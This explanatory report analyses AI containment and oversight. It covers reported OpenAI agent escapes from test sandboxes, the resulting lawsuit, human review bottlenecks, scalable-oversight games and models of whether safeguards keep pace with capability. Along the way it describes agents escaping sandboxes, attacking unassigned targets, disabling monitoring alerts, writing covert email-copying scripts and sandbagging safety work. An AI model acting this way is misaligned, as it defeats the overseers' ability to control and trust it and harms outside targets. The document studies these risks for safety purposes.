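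Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach primarily as an alignment failure rather than a failure of corporate oversight. They worry that talk of losing control makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability. Their criticism of the emphasis seems fair, though the panel did put the security failures first. Both explanations can be true, since OpenAI chose to run the tests without its usual protections and the agents then picked targets that nobody had assigned.

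On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

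The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. NPR reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, so the published incidents are probably an incomplete sample.

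California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The request for a court order matters more. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

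### Whether better engineering is enough

People who think containment can be repaired can argue that the July boundary had particular faults, which investigators have found, and that without those faults the agents would have failed or OpenAI would have caught them early. They can also argue that engineers can correct these faults and keep correcting new ones at least as fast as models find them.

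People who expect containment to keep failing argue that any boundary around a useful system is complex enough to contain unknown errors, and that stronger models find these errors faster. An agent needs only one serious error, or a few it can combine, to escape, so defenders have to find every serious one first.

The two sides can agree about what went wrong in July. The optimists' first premise is well supported, because OpenAI has listed the faults and the Anthropic breaches also happened in misconfigured tests. Their second premise is probably true too, given how large an effect OpenAI measured when it restored its usual protections. It isn't certain, because OpenAI ran that comparison itself, after the fact.

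OpenAI also supports the pessimists' first premise. Its technical report says companies should never assume that any single control is fully robust, and that gaps often appear through human error or through several unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. For example, the September escape came from a new configuration error two months after the July incident, at a company that was spending heavily on preventing escapes. So the fact that each fault is fixable doesn't mean that new ones will stop appearing.

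The sheer number of agents also matters. The July evaluations launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If engineers make escape ten times harder, the chance drops to 18%. If the company then runs ten times as many agents, it returns to 86%. Real agents aren't independent, since copies of one model will often try the same things, and this lowers the figures. But in July one discovery was enough, because it quickly became available to everyone on the message board.

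Several layers of protection help a great deal if they fail independently. If three such layers each miss one attempt in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if a single mistake switches off all three layers 1% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. This is close to what happened in July, when the decision to test models at full strength removed several protections at once. In its report, OpenAI therefore calls for many controls that are independent of one another.

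The disagreement is therefore about whether defenders can find errors faster than agents do. Defenders have some advantages. They can take their time examining the boundary, remove features they don't need, and use their own best models to look for flaws. They can also repair the flaws they find, while an agent that sets off an alarm may not get another try. Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters shows that defenders can't always make full use of the best models, though giving security teams special access seems like an easy fix.

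A sealed environment is hardest to defend against a model stronger than any the defenders have had before. They can test the environment only with the models they already have, but the new model is inside it from the start of its training. OpenAI's research model, for example, was still in development when it caused the July incident. The previous model is a reasonable stand-in for testing if each model is only slightly better than the last, but not if capability rises quickly between tests.

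### How quickly models are improving at cyberattacks

The pessimists' premise that stronger models find flaws faster has the most data behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete half the time, using expert estimates of how long a person would need. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that it doubled roughly every eight months and described that doubling time as an upper bound, so growth could have been faster.

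The institute later cut its estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models had exceeded that trend too.

If a model could handle a one-hour task in mid-2025 and that length doubles every eight months, a model at the start of 2028 could handle a 13-hour task. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, the later model could handle a task of more than 80 hours, or two working weeks. Both projections assume that a trend measured over a few years will continue, and, like METR's, they rest on prepared exercises.

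Models are completing harder tasks as well as longer ones. In early 2024, they completed just over 10% of cybersecurity tasks meant for someone with less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed half, and that year the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years of experience. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

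These figures show that the agents inside a sandbox are becoming more capable attackers, but not how much more likely the sandbox is to fail, because defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. A sandbox built today will have to contain much more capable agents in 2028, so its safety depends on how many flaws engineers remove before then.

### Training without the live internet

Defenders can improve their odds by reducing what they have to defend. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI blocked internet access when it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. In the months before, it had allowed some training runs to browse the web and given others access to the package service. The company used teams of its own agents to test the new boundary and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

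Removing the live internet connection reduces the number of openings because there are fewer settings to get wrong, and an agent that gets out of its sandbox still has further to go before it can reach another company. It should also make monitoring easier, because any request to the internet can trigger an alarm and a monitor doesn't have to separate suspicious requests from legitimate ones.

Cutting agents off from the internet doesn't protect the developer's own systems as well as it protects outside ones. The agents could still damage the machines they run on, and in July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked servers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as OpenAI losing control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. His description fits the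 UN panel's definition of losing control, at least for the days before anyone noticed, but not the stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues, since OpenAI recovered the systems by rebuilding them.

Even with the internet blocked, containment still depends on monitoring inside the boundary. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

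Sealed environments are less realistic than the live internet. An agent that will later search the web has to learn how from saved pages or simulated sites, which are incomplete and go out of date. A model may also learn to tell a simulated internet from the real one, which would weaken the evidence from training just as evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests.

OpenAI may still accept those drawbacks. The most dangerous period for containment is probably while a new model is in training, when the developer knows least about it and hasn't finished aligning it. OpenAI can use a sealed environment during that period, keeping the environment simple and rarely changing it. If engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in a boundary that hardly changes, they may eventually find most of them.

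### Agents that have to be let out

A model leaves the sealed environment when the developer releases it. Customers buy agents to answer their email, search the web and change software on working servers, so few people want a deployed agent without any such access. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in a product for office work less than seven weeks after resuming training behind the new boundary.

Permissions can still limit a deployed agent. For example, a company can let an agent draft emails but allow only a person to send them. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each user or program gets only the access its job requires. It reduces the damage an agent can do, but it protects less than a sealed environment because the agent's job requires some access that could cause harm. Thousands of customers, rather than the developer, also set most of these permissions, and some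 will be careless.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows the difficulty. After its context (the text it was working from) was reset, one of the company's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent no email. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI isn't sure of the cause but suspects it might be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

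Nothing escaped in this case, and the lack of harm is weak evidence about containment either way. But if an agent's job includes sending email, the company can't simply block all email. To distinguish emails the user wants from ones the user would forbid, it has to monitor the agent's actions or trust its alignment.

Agents that work inside an AI company can be only partly sealed off, because they need access to the code, computing clusters and sometimes safeguards that they help maintain. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in October that it had found agents deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. As AI takes over more of the research, companies will want to give such agents more access, so containment is likely to weaken where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

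Deployed agents have protections that the agents in the July test lacked, and OpenAI measured a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks, which suggests that these protections matter a lot. But if the number of agents grows a hundredfold, the number of attacks will be the same as before. Also, the reduction comes from instructions and software that influence what the model does, and a more capable model might ignore them if it had a strong enough reason. The safety of deployed agents therefore depends on a person or another AI system recognising a harmful action among a great many ordinary ones and stopping it in time.

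## Whether people and weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones

A reviewer looking for one harmful action among thousands can miss it for lack of time or ability. An engineer who would recognise a dangerous code change may never open it because 200 other changes are waiting. Another engineer may spend a whole afternoon on a single change and still miss the danger if the AI system that wrote it understands the code better. Hiring more reviewers helps only with the lack of time.

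Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They write that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. Ordinary software companies are already short of time for review. Most evidence about overseers' ability comes from small experiments in which AI models play against each other.

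### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

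The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer about doubled. AI tools did most of the extra reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
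| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume give a rough idea of how much went unexamined. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on 39 and left 61 without a comment. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to 310. People commented on about 65 of them, more than before, but the number without a comment had quadrupled to about 245.

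The loss of human review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. Human reviewers may have been catching few mistakes, the AI tools may have caught the same ones, or the damage may not show up in these figures. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that both measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

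These measures could also miss sabotage, because engineers reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and a flaw that an AI system hid on purpose might break nothing until somebody exploited it. The flat figures are therefore mildly reassuring about accidents but are almost no evidence about sabotage.

This was one company that was keen on AI and had no limit on its AI budget, so the shift was probably larger there than elsewhere. Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20%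 longer to get from first human review to merging than changes of similar size by the same author, so the people who did review AI's work there were not simply approving it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also point out that Anthropic's definition of model-led research requires a person to supervise the work and approve the output, but not to understand it.

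### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper treats capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available for oversight, separately because a company can have capacity and not use it, as happened at OpenAI in July.

Automating AI research can widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people can provide. AI systems doing research produce more experiments and code per hour than people do, and if progress is faster, each decision about what to build next matters more. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to find errors. Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review, better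 models may make fewer mistakes, and AI can help build better oversight tools. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be larger, and they propose measurements to find out.

Suppose an AI company such as Anthropic runs 30,000 agents at once, and each agent takes one action worth checking every ten minutes, such as changing shared code or launching an experiment. That makes 180,000 actions to check an hour. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the company would need 6,000 reviewers on duty at any moment, or about 25,000 staff on 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends.

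No company will do that, so suppose an AI monitor reads everything and passes 1% of the actions to people. The company then needs only 60 reviewers on duty at any time, or about 250 staff in total, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the reviewers see only what the monitor selects. If it passes on 90% of the harmful actions and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the company catches 72%. Hiring more reviewers, or better ones, cannot raise that above 90%. Catching the remaining 10% requires a better monitor, and the monitor is an AI system that may be weaker than the agents it watches.

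Random spot checks help with a different problem. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, who have to explain the work without AI help. If they can't, the work stops until they can. If a fraction f of all projects would fail such an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme can therefore show that staff have widely lost track of what they are building. But if one action in a million is bad, it would take about 4.6 million random checks to have a 99% chance of finding one.

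### What constant approval does to reviewers

The staffing figures are based on a reviewer who is as alert for the thousandth action as for the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). They also accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias). Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

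People's skill may decline as well as their attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared at the rare moments when they have to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average.

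The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues argues for one side, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin are more relevant, but they concern people learning something new. Neither source measures how many errors an engineer catches after a year of supervising agents. That number probably falls, but we don't know by how much.

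The decline is also partly preventable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, having them do some of the work themselves and adding pauses before important approvals. In experiments from the 1990s, people who felt accountable for a decision checked the machine's advice more carefully. But most of these remedies take reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

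### Methods for judging work beyond the overseer's ability

Suppose the reviewer has plenty of time and is fully alert, but the bug-fixing agent is the better programmer. The agent has rewritten the company's login system and claims that the new version is secure. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems. Three ideas have received most of the attention, and this example can illustrate them.

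In a **debate**, two equally capable models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, who might be a person or a smaller model. For example, one model argues that a login system is secure, and the other tries to show a way in. The judge only has to follow the argument, not find the flaw alone. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. It can fail when a dishonest debater makes what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which might have a thousand plausible steps and one mistake that the opponent can't find, even when sure that the conclusion is false. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work that proves guarantees for some kinds of debate and examines when they hold against such arguments, but these results are about idealised debaters.

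**AI-assisted review** is simpler. A second model reads the new code and points out possible problems, and the engineer checks those instead of searching all the code. The company in He and colleagues' study has a basic version of this in its automated reviewers. In a more ambitious version, developers train the stronger model to write solutions in a form that a weaker model can verify.

In a **chain of overseers**, a model that people already trust supervises a slightly stronger one. Once the developers are satisfied with the stronger model, it supervises the next, and so on up to a system that the first overseer could not have judged directly.

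AI tools that review code are common, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company using a formal scalable-oversight protocol in production. The evidence on how well such protocols work therefore comes mostly from experiments and theory.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success falls as the system it supervises gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

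P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues studied how a model's strength in a particular game depends on its general ability. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, and calculated separate Guard and Houdini ratings for each game from match results. They expected that a model below some level of general ability wouldn't be able to play the game at all. Above that level, its rating in the game would rise in a straight line with general ability until it reached a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern, and they went on to study four games that look more like oversight.

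| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

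Engels and colleagues estimated these percentages from lines they fitted to the match results, assuming the Guard can use a chain of overseers wherever that helps. Even so, three of the four are barely better than the 9% that the plain formula gives for a 400-point disadvantage. The figure for Debate is much higher because the judge chooses between two answers, so guessing alone would be right half the time. At this gap, the debate added less than two percentage points to that.

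The plain formula is only a rough guide here, because a 400-point gap in general ability needn't become a 400-point gap in a particular game. A success rate of 13.5% in Mafia, for example, corresponds to a disadvantage of about 320 points. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. This is encouraging because, in games like these, a company could improve its oversight by using a better overseer, even if the supervised system improved just as much.

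In Backdoor Code, the game closest to the work of coding agents, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. This was because weaker models often wrote hidden faults that didn't work, so the Guard won by default. When a fault did work, stronger models were no better at hiding it than weaker ones. The tests used models such as GPT-4o, and those of 2026 write far better code, so Guards today should win this way less often. The second premise of the argument describes safeguards like this, which work partly because the system is clumsy.

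### When a chain of overseers helps

A chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Splitting a large gap into small ones makes each link easier but adds more places to fail. The net effect depends on how much the task favours the Guard, measured by how many points ahead the Guard would be against a Houdini of equal general ability. The table applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game, for both players.

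| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If overseers have no advantage, a chain lowers the chance of success. Each of two 200-point links succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If overseers have a 400-point advantage, a chain helps slightly at this total gap of 400 points and much more at larger ones. With that advantage, when the final system is 1,600 points stronger than the first overseer, direct supervision works about 0.1% of the time and a chain of eight links works about 11% of the time, so even the chain usually fails.

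The Guard's advantage on the task therefore matters at least as much as the gap in ability. If the Guard is 100 points weaker than its opponent, it has a 36% chance of winning on a neutral task and an 85% chance on a task that favours it by 400 points. This is why Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

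Developers also have to keep each new generation of models under control. If every generation carried a 10% risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of still being in control would halve in about seven generations. With a 1% risk, it would halve in about 69. A method that usually works may therefore not be good enough, though these percentages are only illustrative because nobody has measured the real risk per generation.

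### Whether the games resemble real work

The games probably make oversight look harder than it is. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to be hostile, whereas most agents usually try to do what the user asked. A 10% success rate against a hostile agent therefore doesn't mean that 90% of ordinary work goes wrong. The Guard in Backdoor Code also saw only the program, but a company can combine a monitor with restricted permissions, logs and human review, and can shut an agent down after one suspicious act.

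In other respects the games are too easy. The hidden faults were in short programs and were often obvious to people, while a real fault might depend on how several files interact. Debaters in the experiment opposed each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, much as OpenAI's agents cooperated in July. Each game also ended with a clear winner, but developers who misjudge a piece of AI research may never find out.

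The Wargames result is probably the least informative, because describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out, and a third model decided who had won. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an unreliable measure of ability, since people may vote for answers they like rather than answers that are right. A monitor being 400 points behind therefore doesn't mean that a company will lose control nine times out of ten. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that the result depends heavily on the kind of task, and that a weaker overseer needs one where it starts with a large advantage.

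### Making the overseer's job easier

Optimists about oversight reply that such an advantage is common, because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, an engineer who couldn't have made a program run twice as fast can still time it before and after the change. If most of the work that matters is easier to check than to do, a weaker overseer can supervise a much stronger system.

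The reply is right about many tasks, but checking that something works is easier than checking that it does nothing else. For example, a small function that accepts two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to test them all. Any realistic amount of testing would miss a fault that appears for only one input. A mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once, but engineers can't yet prove much about frontier AI systems or the large programs those systems write. For the bug-fixing agent, it is easy to check that the bug is gone but hard to check that the repair didn't open a way into the customer database.

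Companies can also give the overseer more time and computing power than the system it supervises. If a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw each time it reads the code, and the readings are independent, 20 readings give it an 88% chance. In practice the readings aren't independent, because a model that can't recognize a trick on the first reading usually can't on the twentieth. Repeated readings also produce more false alarms. If each reading wrongly flags 1% of harmless code, 20 readings flag up to 18% of it, which people then have to check. Extra computing power helps most when an overseer misses flaws at random, and least when it lacks the knowledge to recognize them.

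A third reply is that developers can choose the tasks. They can ask for many small changes instead of one large one, require tests or proofs with every change, and refuse to delegate work that nobody can check. This is probably the most dependable reply, since it doesn't require the overseer to get any smarter. It also gives up the most value, because the agents of 2028 are valuable for the long projects they can do independently. And some of the work that companies most need from AI is hard to check. Chan and colleagues note that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. Developers can check whether a new training method raises a model's test scores, but they have no answer key for whether the model is aligned.

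These measures could keep oversight workable for the next few generations of models on tasks whose results people or programs can verify, provided that companies pay for the checking. Debate and extra computing power for the overseer may not keep working for systems that exceed human ability in every area, because a judge can still be unable to follow the argument, and a superhuman debater could learn to exploit mistakes that people make consistently.

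Chains of overseers have a further weakness at that level because people can judge only the first few links themselves. After that they depend on AI overseers, and nobody has shown how to verify that those overseers are aligned. A model that quietly underperformed on safety work, as GPT-6 Astra did, would make a poor supervisor. Companies may also use these methods to train and sell systems too advanced for their own staff to check, and will want to do so as soon as the methods seem to work.

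## Whether safeguards can improve as fast as the systems they guard

Debate and chains of overseers are still mostly research, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI quickly improved the safeguards it was already using. Earlier escapes had gone on for weeks, but when an agent escaped in September, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its newer monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

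OpenAI built those monitors with that incident in mind, but there is still a strong case that safeguards can keep pace. OpenAI had neglected safeguards it already knew how to build, so it could improve a lot just by using them. More capable AI also does much of the work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a monitoring system in which probes check a model's internal activity, a second model reviews its conduct, and AI agents investigate suspicious cases. OpenAI's strongest models also attack its training environment to find weaknesses, so each new model gives the company a better attacker to practise against. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI expects its models to drive most security work soon.

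If this continues, the systems of 2028 will have safeguards that nobody could have built in 2026. For the optimists to be right, the safeguards have to improve about as fast as the systems, but they don't have to be perfect.

### How long a margin lasts

A simple race with invented numbers shows how much depends on the two rates. Suppose today's safeguards could still hold a system eight times as capable as today's best, which is a margin of three doublings. Capability doubles every C months and safeguard strength doubles every S months. After t months, capability has doubled t/C times and safeguard strength t/S times. If C is shorter than S, a margin of M doublings runs out after

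t = M / (1/C − 1/S) months.

If safeguards start three doublings ahead of capability (M = 3) and double every six months (S = 6), the margin lasts 36 months when capability doubles every four months and 18 months when it doubles every three. Counting from the end of 2026, the safeguards would fail at the end of 2029 in the first case and in mid-2028 in the second. If they started only one doubling ahead, they would fail after 12 and 6 months, respectively. If safeguards improve at least as fast as capability, the margin never runs out.

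AI can speed up both kinds of work. The table starts from C = 4 and S = 6 and shows what happens when AI doubles the speed of one or both.

| What AI speeds up | C | S | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| Both | 2 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Capability only | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Safeguards only | 4 months | 3 months | It keeps growing |

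Speeding up both equally therefore doesn't preserve the margin. The safeguards still fail after nine doublings of capability, and those doublings arrive in half the time. To stop the margin from shrinking in this example, AI would have to speed up work on safeguards 1.5 times as much as it speeds up work on capability.

### What could count as safeguard strength

Safeguard strength has no agreed unit, but one option is to say it doubles whenever the share of harmful attempts that succeed halves. By this measure, strength can grow extremely fast. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests of whether outside attackers could recover the hidden reasoning of its models. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The success rate fell by a factor of 270, or about eight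 doublings of strength, between models released less than three months apart.

Extending that trend would be a mistake. OpenAI repaired one weakness and tested the repair itself, and the attackers were simulated outsiders, so the result is weak evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own. Other safeguards got weaker in 2026, including monitors that read only a model's reasoning. S differs between safeguards, and an average would hide the problem, because a safety case can fail when any one of the safeguards it depends on fails.

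The formula needs a different measure, the highest level of capability at which a safeguard still works. Developers can't observe this directly because they would need a system that doesn't exist yet. They can test an old monitor on a newer model to see how quickly it becomes less effective, but this measures only the past margin.

The model also fails if capability jumps suddenly. A sudden doubling would take 12 months off the 36-month margin. Between Sol and Astra, the length of maths problem that OpenAI's models could solve without written reasoning grew more than eightfold, or slightly more than three doublings. If the relevant capability jumped that far, the whole margin would disappear between one release and the next. A safeguard can also lose its strength all at once, as chain-of-thought monitoring would if a company switched to models that reason without text.

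### EleutherAI's model of the race

EleutherAI has built a much fuller model that tracks the labour used to build future AI systems. Humans do some of this labour and AI does the rest, either cooperatively or uncooperatively. Labour is uncooperative if a mature audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. An example is an agent tampering with its successor's training data.

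| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI labour today | 5% | Developers' tests and monitors find about 2.5%, and EleutherAI assumes they miss half |
| Leakage, the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | about 6% | The value that keeps today's share stable |
| Share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers | 50% | Loose evidence pointing to 30–90% |
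| Time for known misbehaviour to halve | 4 months | Scores in five Anthropic model cards |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and efficiency |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 times | Judgement |

The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is m/(m + e), where m is the stock of monitoring and e is the stock of ways to escape it. Cooperative AI and people add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e by working on evasion, and e also grows because larger and more automated systems have more places where faults can go unnoticed.

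In EleutherAI's central case, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% of AI labour, even though known misbehaviour halves in four months and AI labour takes five months to double. In the simple race, those rates would keep the safeguards ahead forever. The results differ because developers in the central case can fix only the misbehaviour they have found, and fixing it takes time. At the start, fixes cover only about 28% of all misbehaviour.

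People still do about five-sixths of the work at the model's starting point, so uncooperative AI has little influence on the next generation. If AI later does nearly all of the work and 5 of every 100 units of labour are uncooperative, those 5 produce 5 uncooperative units in the next generation, and the other 95 produce about 6 more. Fixes remove 28% of these 11, leaving about 8, so the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 8%. As the share grows, more work also goes into evasion. By the model's equations, monitoring covers only about a third of misbehaviour once the share settles at 25%.

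EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. When it drew the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges, the share stayed under 10% in 35% of cases. About three times as much monitoring would keep the central case under 10%, as would fixing known faults about six times as fast. But even extremely fast fixing only lowers the share to about 8%, because undetected faults remain, so increasing monitoring is the better option. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If three times the monitoring needed three times the computing power, it would add about 60%, which is expensive but feasible.

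On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% when AI labour is ten times human labour. EleutherAI assumes that AI initially speeds up developers by about 20%, which would put the crossing around the end of 2028. That starting speedup looks too low for Anthropic, where METR's later assessment implies a pace of twice the old rate with AI and about 1.2 times the old rate without it. In EleutherAI's terms, AI labour at Anthropic had already reached about two-thirds of human labour. If it doubled every five months, it would reach ten times human labour by about the middle of 2028, though this date is as uncertain as METR's estimate.

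The model also has no separate term for the speed of AI progress, because EleutherAI measures everything against the growth of AI labour. Faster progress takes the industry along the same path in less time, but only if fixing misbehaviour speeds up too. If AI labour doubled every three months and known misbehaviour still took four months to halve, the fix rate relative to that growth would fall well below the central estimate. EleutherAI finds that uncooperative AI then takes over the whole pool.

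The main reason to doubt the gloomy result is that most of today's misbehaviour doesn't reproduce itself. For example, an agent that cheats on a test doesn't usually make the next model more likely to cheat. EleutherAI treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing because it expects the self-reproducing kind to become more common. If only a tenth of observed misbehaviour is self-reproducing, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%. On the other hand, EleutherAI assumes that leakage stays constant, although alignment may get harder as systems take on more ambitious goals.

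The 35% figure therefore mostly reflects the ranges that EleutherAI chose. The model's structure deserves more confidence, particularly the point that fast repairs don't help with faults nobody finds. In the model, a low rate of observed misbehaviour is only modest evidence of safety. If that rate hasn't risen by the time AI labour equals human labour, the chance of staying under 10% increases from 35% to 60%. Every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart with almost the same observed misbehaviour.

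### Four layers of protection

Developers typically combine several safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers. Alignment training would make the bug-fixing agent less likely to try anything harmful. A sandbox would limit which machines it could reach, and blocking safeguards would stop certain actions, such as deleting a database. Monitoring would alert people to whatever the other layers missed.

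OpenAI relies on the layers to different degrees as a model develops. During training, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring and allows no live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, the sandbox has to allow more access, so alignment and the controls built into the product matter more. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

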